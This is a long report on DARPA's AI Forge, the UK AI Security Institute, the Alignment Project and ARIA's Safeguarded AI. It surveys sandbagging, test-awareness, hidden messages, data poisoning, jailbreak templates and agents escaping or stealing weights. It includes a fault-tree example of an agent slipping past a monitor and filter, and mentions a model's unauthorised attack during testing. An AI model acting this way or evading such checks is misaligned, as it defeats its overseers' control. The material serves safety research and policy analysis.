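At least one member of the alignment community welcomed AI Forge. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced Marge's letter to universities as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

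### The fifteen challenges

The June list has five challenges in each subject.

| AI interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour and predict it under stress | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for guidance | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that appear only after long interactions | Record where every component came from, including those written by AI | Defend against attackers who adapt |
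| Automate explanations and keep verifying them | Contain agents securely | Keep groups of agents working when an attacker has subverted some |
| Explain an agent's goals, plans and actions | Correct agents while they are running | Secure models that keep learning in use |
| Evaluate scientific work that exceeds human expertise | Design tests that predict performance in use | Agree on credible measures of robustness |

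Several of these challenges continue the earlier programmes. The one on poisoned data addresses the same problem as TrojAI, but DARPA now assumes that nobody can check all the data behind a large model, and asks for ways to limit the damage. The one on predictive tests resembles AIQ but focuses more on rare catastrophic failures.

DARPA hopes to steer the wider AI community by having university teams first reduce the technical risk of a problem, so that frontier companies then find it worth investing in. The plan is reasonable where companies avoid a problem because it is too uncertain, but less so where their customers don't need the answer.

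### Familiar terms with new meanings

Because DARPA prefers "operational" interpretability, a team could win interpretability funding without finding out how any model works inside. The challenge on long interactions calls for explanations without any access to a model's internals, and the challenge on scientific work is about checking results.

DARPA defines control broadly enough to cover both the containment challenge, which is based on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's, and the uncertainty challenge, which is about training models to have the right goals.

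DARPA uses "goal misgeneralization" in an unusual sense. Safety researchers generally use the term for a model that stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. DARPA describes it as a learned capability that works in training and then fails. The difference matters for testing, because a test for lost competence would miss a model that competently pursues the wrong goal.

DARPA defines control as carrying out "human intent", but the challenges soon focus on the operator's intent. None of the 15 covers when a system should refuse an operator's order, or how it should treat other people affected by the order. Designers of public chatbots can hardly avoid these questions. A military might answer that its law and chain of command already deal with them, but someone would still have to translate that answer into a system's behaviour.

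Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing as it receives new data, is the clearest case of a funder settling a question before the research starts. DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining may be too slow for a changing battlefield. It then asks how to stop an enemy from poisoning the data stream. The call has no obvious place for a researcher to argue that such models shouldn't be in weapons at all. DARPA's position also makes testing harder, because a continually learning model may be different a week after it passes thirty thousand tests, and the results may no longer apply.

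### Do companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that its challenges have no immediate commercial payoff, so industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge goes further, claiming that the market "will not solve this organically". DARPA's report gives no figures for what companies spend, and an agency starting a programme has reason to stress the gap in industry funding.

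The companies' publications don't fit the claim very well. The first interpretability challenge is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and Anthropic published experiments on this in March 2025. When its researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The experiments covered selected examples, so plenty of work remains, but the company had clearly not overlooked the problem.

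AI companies and defence agencies also share an interest in robustness. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models of quite different sizes. DARPA describes the threat similarly, as a small, constant number of manipulated files. In the same month, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Companies have commercial reasons to work on robustness, since business customers also don't want agents that leak their files.

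The claim is more convincing for particular settings, since few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of classification, or an explanation that a military official can use to certify a weapon. Public papers are also an imperfect guide to companies' effort, because companies keep some research private and may spend little on topics they publish about. It seems that companies work on most of the 15 subjects but have less reason to solve them for military conditions. If so, AI Forge would add requirements to problems the field already had.

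### The second list and the first awards

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and there was a second list by November 2026. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, sets out this list in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new list has nine broader challenges and adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which now includes the evaluation of scientific work, previously part of interpretability. One new challenge is to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. No challenge title now mentions continual learning, although the work could still fit under the broader headings.

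Frequent revision keeps the list current but puts pressure on applicants. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a rejected team may try again only if its idea fits the latest challenges. Projects last 12 months, so the list will probably change before a team has finished. The university centres that the weapons programme funded in 1997, by contrast, had at least five years.

The rules also affect who can take part. In its request for information, DARPA mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and the first round had a cap of $1.5 million, excluding computing. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so its researchers may have to compete with each other first. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and the national laboratories can't take part at all. But the work must qualify as fundamental research, and teams should release what they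 produce under permissive open-source licences. Other researchers will be able to build on it, unlike the classified part of SABER.

In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* showed the first round as closed, with 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The site's home page still named no winners in late November. Even a project that started in December would not finish until the end of 2027, and only then could anyone begin to compare the winners' research with the work the rejected teams went on to do.

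## The UK AI Security Institute: testing, safety cases and national security

By the time DARPA closed the first round of AI Forge, Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing advanced models for almost three years. It is part of the science ministry, and its own staff do much of its research. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", so we can compare its agenda before and after ministers gave it a security mission.

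### From "all the risks" to security

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate advanced models. In November 2023, ministers promised that it would test models before and after release and examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility that humanity loses control of AI (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). By February 2024 it had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

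Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

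Both statements could be true only if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle (2025) soon made this claim in *AI Security Institute*, telling Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the start, also said that its focus had always been security. This is hard to reconcile with the launch in 2023, when ministers mentioned bias before any other risk. But a launch announcement is poor evidence of how staff spend their time, and both men had reason to stress continuity. It is unclear how much research stopped when the renaming ended the institute's commitment to study bias.

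In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed, citing scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry, was more worried about the security work itself. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf feared that superficial tests would make AI look ready for military use when it wasn't, and called for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. By contrast, Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute still concentrated on narrow risks when it could have helped people put AI to use.

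Kyle (2025) replied in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. This answers the concern that nobody in government would work on bias, but it is a weaker answer for the most advanced models, because the institute was the team that tested them before release and a funding scheme does not provide that access. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control stayed in the institute's remit.

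### The agenda of May 2025

Three months later, UK AISI published its research agenda. It prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. It also prefers solutions that a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. Bias tends to rank low on these criteria, partly because even fairly simple software can discriminate.

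| Area | Main question | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help people attack computer systems? | More than 80 automated tests |
| Dual-use science | How much can a scientifically skilled model help people do harm? | Not published |
| Criminal misuse | Does AI help criminals more than the internet already does? | Asking models for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
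| Autonomous systems | Could an AI system escape human control? | 50 tasks related to self-replication |
| Societal resilience | What happens as society comes to depend on AI? | Interviews and data on how people use AI |
| Human influence | Can AI manipulate people? | A game in which players work out whether a chat partner is lying |
| Safeguards | Can attackers get round a model's protections? | Attacks by in-house experts |
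| Control | Can a company contain an AI system that works against it? | Replicas of AI companies' code and infrastructure |
| Alignment | Can developers prevent an AI system from attempting harm at all? | Theory and experiments on honesty |

The agenda kept more social questions than the press release implied. Under societal resilience, the institute planned to study overreliance on AI, labour market disruption and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The last of these is close to misinformation. Discrimination doesn't appear in any of the nine areas.

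The institute withholds the details of its work on dual-use science and some of its test tasks. Withholding the tasks is sensible, because developers could otherwise train a model on them, but it also prevents outsiders from fully repeating the tests.

### Testing for the worst case

The institute mainly wants to know the most that a skilled and determined person could do with a model. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a release, but they often underestimate this. So for cyber risks, security and AI experts also work with the model on open-ended problems and measure how much human help it needs. Another team tries to raise the model's performance with better prompts, tools or further training. To study less skilled attackers, the institute planned experiments comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

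A model could defeat such tests by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute plans to test for versions of this problem in which a model recognises that it is being tested, behaves well until a date when the tests are likely to be over, or misbehaves too rarely for a small sample to catch. It is also studying countermeasures, such as reading the model's written reasoning and training simple detectors on its internal activity.

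Early tests with AgentHarm, a public set of tests the institute built for AI agents, showed that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, even when nobody tried to trick them. Simple prompt templates could get past refusals, and the models stayed competent while carrying out harmful multi-step tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

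The 2025 agenda also included plans for cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out every step of an attack. The ranges would imitate company networks and the systems that run industrial equipment. Some might imitate an AI company's defences, to test whether a model could break in and steal a copy of another model.

### Fault trees and control diagrams

Nobody can use past cases to estimate the risk that an AI system will copy itself out of a company. The institute has therefore adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers also have to reason about disasters that are rare or have never happened.

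One of them is fault tree analysis, which engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for a missile system. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose an AI agent tries to send a secret file out of a company. To succeed, it has to get past a monitoring program, which misses such attempts with probability 0.1, and a network filter, which fails to block them with probability 0.05. An AND gate joins the two failures. If they are independent, the chance of both is

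0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one in 200. But if everything that defeats the filter also fools the monitor, the chance is

0.05 × 1 = 0.05,

or one in 20. The monitor then adds no protection at all. If the failures are only partly linked, the figure lies somewhere in between.

Suppose there is also a 0.01 chance that the agent finds a route neither safeguard covers. The analyst adds this route to the tree with an OR gate. If the safeguards are independent, the total risk is about 0.015, and two-thirds of it comes from the uncovered route, so the company should close that route first. If the safeguards are fully linked, the total is about 0.06, and making them fail for different reasons matters far more than closing the route. A fault tree can set research priorities in this way, much as the ratio of margin to uncertainty does at the weapons laboratories.

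AI safeguards can fail together in many ways. If the monitor and the filter both rely on versions of the same language model, one misleading message may fool both. Unlike a failing reactor pump, an agent trying to escape can also wait until both safeguards are weak. The institute plans to test whether AI systems can coordinate without communicating, or hide messages in ordinary text. Either ability would make it riskier to use one AI system to guard another.

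The probabilities are also hard to estimate. An engineer can look up how often pumps of a certain type have failed, but developers have no such record for a new AI safeguard and must infer its failure rate from tests.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is useful for analyzing accidents in which every part works as designed. The analyst draws a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback they receive, then asks whether each control action could cause harm if someone failed to take it, took it in the wrong circumstances, mistimed it, or stopped it too early or too late.

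An engineer at an AI company might be responsible for pausing an agent when its activity looks suspicious, but see only a daily summary that the agent writes. Even if the pause button works, the engineer is alert, and the summary contains no false statements, the engineer may learn of a problem hours too late. A fault tree that traces accidents to broken parts could easily miss this, because no part is broken. The institute expects control diagrams to be one of the best ways to find weaknesses inside AI companies.

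### Safety cases as a source of problems

Safety cases also come from older industries. British regulators require them from nuclear sites, and Britain extended the requirement to offshore operators after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Those regulators can refuse permission if the argument is weak, but the institute has no such power and uses safety cases mainly to find out what researchers don't yet know.

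Its staff write sketches of the argument a company might one day have to make. One sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims:

- A red team has brought out the full extent of the model's ability to steal data.
- The control measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
- The company's prediction of the chance of a leak errs on the side of caution.

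Each claim raises research problems. Sandbagging would undermine the red team's result, and real use may differ from the tests in ways nobody has thought of. Predicting a model's behaviour in real use from these tests is as hard as the weapons laboratories' task of extrapolating from tested designs, and it is harder if the model has a goal of leaking data.

Control fits easily into a security remit because it treats an AI system much like a disloyal employee. The institute focuses on AI systems inside the companies that build them. It worries that these systems might steal secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run unauthorised copies of themselves, or sabotage safety research. It also hopes to borrow from traditional security, which deals with human threats. Unlike DARPA, it uses "control" in the sense safety researchers usually do.

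The institute expects control to become unreliable for much more capable systems, so it also works on alignment, starting with honesty. One approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. The institute hopes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Its alignment team wants to prove that a system will be honest if training has converged, meaning that further training would no longer change the system's behaviour. The team would still need evidence that training converges.

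A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater may be able to quickly build a tangled argument that an honest debater needs exponentially longer to refute. For example, if an argument took 50 steps to build and 2⁵⁰ steps to refute, the honest debater would need about 10¹⁵ steps.

When a safety case sketch lacks evidence, the institute turns the gap into a problem that outsiders can work on. For example, it has asked for ways to find the inputs that would make a model behave maliciously. Interpretability researchers could work on that without explaining the whole model. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes grants of up to £200,000 for academics and nonprofits through its Challenge Fund. The larger Alignment Project also pays for outside work.

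Some of these problems originated outside the institute. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, and Irving later joined the institute. His hiring helped bring the problem into government, which then began promoting it to universities.

### Inspect

Inspect is the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. A researcher supplies the tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results, and can then run the same test on many models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They would like it to become the standard tool for companies and commercial testing firms as well, partly because British firms could then recruit people who already know it.

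Shared software makes tests easier to run and results easier to compare. But researchers who use Inspect don't have to study the institute's questions, and could use it to study bias, for example. AgentHarm and ControlArena, the institute's public set of replica company environments, are more likely to influence what people study because they have particular threats built in. AgentHarm has been downloaded thousands of times, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited it, which shows that researchers noticed it, though perhaps not that they changed their plans.

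### Access by permission

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason for putting the American review first: "because they're American companies".

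The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

The White House reversed its request in October, as the Telegraph revealed and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between press reports of the request and of its reversal, so the actual interruption may have been somewhat longer or shorter. Even a 17-day interruption could cover the last weeks before a release, when a company can most easily fix what testers find.

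*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when their assessment of a model differs from the institute's. But a British law might not be enough, since most developers of the leading models are based in the United States or China, and the US government was the one that intervened in September.

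AI companies are in effect patrons of the institute because they control its access to their models, while the institute is itself a patron to universities. This could affect what the institute publishes, since a company may withhold its next model from a tester that embarrasses it. That risk is one reason Khlaaf demands that evaluation be separate from industry partnerships. It would be reassuring if the institute publicly contradicted a company about a model the company wanted to release and still received the next one.

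The dispute has already led to proposals for a different agenda. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on testing before release. They say it could instead help set requirements for private testing firms and research how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They also advise it against becoming a research funder, although it already funds research.

### The letter of November 2026

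On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was mainly about whether people could keep control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

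*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a blunter passage, in which they told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. To show how far automation had gone, they also told him that OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

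Burnham had the letter published the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. It would have four guardrails:

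- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and offered its expertise to other countries. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest budget included another £500 million, but that has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, as well as for testing advanced models. He asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, so its access would still depend on their consent.

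Twenty-one months after the renaming, the institute's most prominent warning was about loss of control. The problem had stayed on the agenda under the security remit, which may have helped to keep it there, since ministers can easily describe an AI system that escapes control as a threat to the country. Kyle had named loss of control as a concern within days of the change. He had also ruled out a focus on bias, and none of Burnham's four guardrails mentions bias.

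## Two British funding programmes: the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI

When the UK institute's directors sent their warning to Andy Burnham, two British programmes were already paying people from other disciplines to look for ways to keep AI under control. The institute's Alignment Project gives grants for research on alignment and control. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, runs Safeguarded AI, which began as a plan to let powerful AI systems act only through a mathematical checkpoint. Several people behind the Alignment Project have left the government, and ARIA has redirected Safeguarded AI towards secure software.

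### Turning gaps into other people's problems

In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team explained how it hoped to recruit outsiders to fill the gaps in its safety case sketches. The team expected many of these gaps to turn out to be well-defined problems in existing fields. It would then find experts in those fields who weren't working on alignment, and pay them to start. A complexity theorist, who studies how much computation a problem requires, could contribute without first forming a view on AI safety as a whole. The team thought there were already enough such problems to occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

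The team argued that the work should be coordinated because researchers left to themselves pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that a safety argument depends on.

The team started with honesty, partly because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action might cause harm. It also wanted "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The team chose this compromise because it feared that experiments on current models would provide too little evidence about future ones, and that full formal verification might be too hard.

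### Debate and the hidden error

Debate between AI systems is the approach the team has worked out in most detail. In a simple version, debater A answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions and answering each of those. Debater B picks an answer that looks wrong, and A has to split that question in turn. Eventually the question is small enough for a human judge to check. If A splits each question into ten, six rounds would divide the original into

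10⁶ = 1,000,000 small questions,

of which the judge has to check only one. But this works only if B can find the wrong answer whenever there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example from Beth Barnes to show how B can fail. Suppose A falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges, so A's claim about that range is false.

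B can easily discover that A's overall claim is wrong. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x always leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 15,

2¹⁴ = 16,384 = 15 × 1,092 + 4.

The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Computers can do the same for a 600-digit number, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors if they are large. (RSA encryption relies on this.) So B knows that A is wrong but not which range to challenge, and a guess would be right one time in ten. If A hides the error again in each later round, B's chance falls by a factor of ten each time. Questioning A may not help either, since A may not know where the error is.

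This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and the prover–estimator protocol is a theoretical answer to it. A becomes the prover and still splits the question. B becomes the estimator and gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, so it no longer has to locate the error. The prover may then dispute one of the estimates, and the debate continues on that claim. With one error hidden among ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover could not do much better without knowing where the factor is. But ten claims that are each only 90% likely do little to support the conclusion that all ten are true, so the prover's case fails.

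The protocol relies on computational indistinguishability, which means nobody with realistic computing power can tell two things apart. Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition of secure encryption uses the same idea, and Goldwasser now advises the Alignment Project.

The drawback is that some true claims become hard to defend. Suppose the prover splits the factors into 1,000 ranges, and treat the ranges as independent for simplicity. If each has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, the chance that none of them does is

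0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the figure for each range is 99.99%, the result is about 90%. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate changes the conclusion from "probably not prime" to "probably prime". The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion. The team expected most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step, and listed how to relax the requirement as an open problem.

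The institute's safety case sketch for debate makes four claims, and even a perfect protocol would support only one of them, that the game rewards correct answers. A developer would also have to show that training has taught the systems to play the game well. This is a question for learning theory, since a model might avoid trying out behaviour that training would then reinforce. The other two claims are that the system will behave similarly in real use and that it's enough for the system to be right most of the time. Suppose a proof limits errors to one answer in 10,000. Standard theory treats those errors as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently capable system might save its wrong answer for a decision that matters. DARPA has the same worry about rare failures, but in this case the model itself is the attacker.

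Researchers in other fields can work on other gaps. Human judges may be wrong in predictable ways, which cognitive scientists can study. A model could hide a message in its choice among many acceptable answers, a problem close to those in cryptography. Game theorists can work out which strategies the debaters will settle on.

In May 2025 the team still wanted experiments on whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice when AI systems debate. On a research forum, one reader of its plan didn't expect debate to succeed but thought some of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. A grant for work on predictable human error therefore isn't wasted if developers end up using another method.

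### Sixty projects

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI safety institute, the research charity CIFAR, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA among the project's partners. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

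The fund's call listed eleven research areas, from information theory and cryptography to AI control, though applicants could also propose other topics. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". The institute wrote the questions discipline by discipline, and its *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field.

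UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that the Alignment Project had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined the fund, bringing the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. AI companies were helping to pay for research on the safety of their own products, though the fund's advisers also included academics and the head of an independent safety group.

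Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets before the final decision, so the institute could influence a project before paying for it. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded are an unusually good comparison group, because they had the same help as the winners. If they did the research anyway, the grants mattered less than the staff's help.

The announcements describe nine projects in some detail. The institute's own post describes three, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian ones, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two more. The table sorts them by main method or by the leaders' field, and a few could go in more than one row.

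| Discipline | Projects |
|---|---|
| Statistics | Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect (Alberta); finding out whether corrective training works on behaviour that resists it (Alberta); working out what data would capture people's honest preferences (Stanford) |
| Economics and game theory | Designing rules, incentives and memory for AI systems (Yale and MIT); proving guarantees for groups of AI agents (Toronto) |
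| Physics | Using simulated particle-physics data to study how models learn (Toronto); testing a training method with more predictable results (Stanford) |
| Machine learning | Building an AI system that explains and checks hypotheses but has little agency of its own (LawZero); modelling mathematically how training produces a misaligned system (Stanford) |

Seven of the nine projects draw mainly on fields other than machine learning, as the institute wanted. It is less clear how many of the researchers are new to AI. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, already worked on AI safety, and three of the four Canadian leaders hold research chairs in AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are better examples of people applying established expertise to a new subject. None of the nine is mainly about complexity theory or cryptography, where the team's own ideas were most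 developed. But funders tend to advertise projects that are easy to explain, so the other 51 may well be different.

### Resolution

In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. By then the team behind the fund was breaking up. In June Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its alignment team helped found a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon became Resolution. More of their colleagues were to join them. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn.

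The next month Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. This grant to one nonprofit, made after a six-week process, is more than four times the total of all 60 Alignment Project grants.

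Resolution's research areas resemble the institute's, and include debate, complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. The organisation intends to publish openly by default and to use AI systems for much of the research. In that sense the institute's agenda has spread, and a far richer funder is now paying for it. But Irving brought debate to the institute, so the agenda was partly his before it was the government's. Coefficient Giving was also funding alignment research before the institute existed, and might have backed him without it. The institute can more plausibly take credit for the list of problems and for bringing it to hundreds of applicants.

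The institute clearly lost people it needed. Its grants came with an offer of continuing advice from the alignment team, so the 60 projects may now have fewer people to advise them. The departures may also explain why there was no second round in 2026, though the institute gave no reason and the timing is only suggestive. From July to October its UK AISI blog was mostly about cyber tests, red-teaming and biology, with nothing on alignment theory. That is weak evidence, because the alignment team had published much of its theory elsewhere. The institute still does experimental work on alignment. In October, for example, it examined why the Anthropic model Mythos 5 carried out an unauthorised attack during one of its tests.

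Resolution's founders say they didn't join an AI company because they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves too hard, and because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They give no comparable reasons for leaving the government, but money and scale are likely ones, since they hope to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to pay well above academic and nonprofit rates. They acknowledge that experienced researchers are already scarce and that their recruitment may make the shortage worse. They don't plan to train people at the start of their careers, so that work falls to universities and smaller groups. Part of the grant is for funding outside research, and it would be a good sign for the institute's agenda if some of that money kept the institute's former grant-holders in the field.

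### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

Safeguarded AI sought a more ambitious kind of guarantee. David Dalrymple, its first director, planned it around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI system's proposed action meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Together they form a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world.

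For example, an AI system might control a battery on an electricity grid. The world model could be

next charge = s − u − w,

where s is the current charge in megawatt-hours, u is the amount the system releases over the next hour, and w is an unplanned loss of between 0 and 2. The specification might be that the charge never falls below 20, because a hospital needs that much in reserve. If the charge is 40 and the system proposes to release 15, the worst case is 40 − 15 − 2 = 23, and the gatekeeper allows it. If the system proposes 20, the worst case is 18, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and uses a safe default instead. The check works however the AI system reached its proposal, much as Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing down worked however a spy had altered the text editor.

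ARIA hoped to offer the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, with tests in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It also hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to give £18 million of the programme's £59 million to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning, while other teams built the mathematical tools and the applications.

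### Why ARIA changed the plan

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part before choosing the nonprofit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that AI companies would probably develop most of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's money. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject all the applicants. When a colleague suggested stopping, he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

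In 2026, ARIA dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main area for demonstrations. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to events that disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if an attacker can use a similar AI system without one.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director and wrote a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million into mathematical tools and admits that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers can't easily break.

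Dalrymple was already considering a formally verified firewall before Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS at DARPA, became head of ARIA, so her appointment does not explain his interest in one. Such a firewall would protect connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once made over dedicated wires and now make over the internet.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because it decided that others would do it anyway, and it put the money elsewhere. That is a good reason, and few funders act on it so openly. But the change left ARIA's original question largely unanswered. ARIA had asked how to make a powerful AI system's actions safe, and now mostly asks how AI can help people build safer software and other systems. It gives less attention to the problem of an AI system that works against its users.

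A funder this flexible can be awkward for researchers in other fields. Up to five teams could get funding to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million, but ARIA then withdrew the £18 million. Existing application projects could finish. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business to find out where guaranteed AI would help. ARIA was considering extensions for only a few of these projects.

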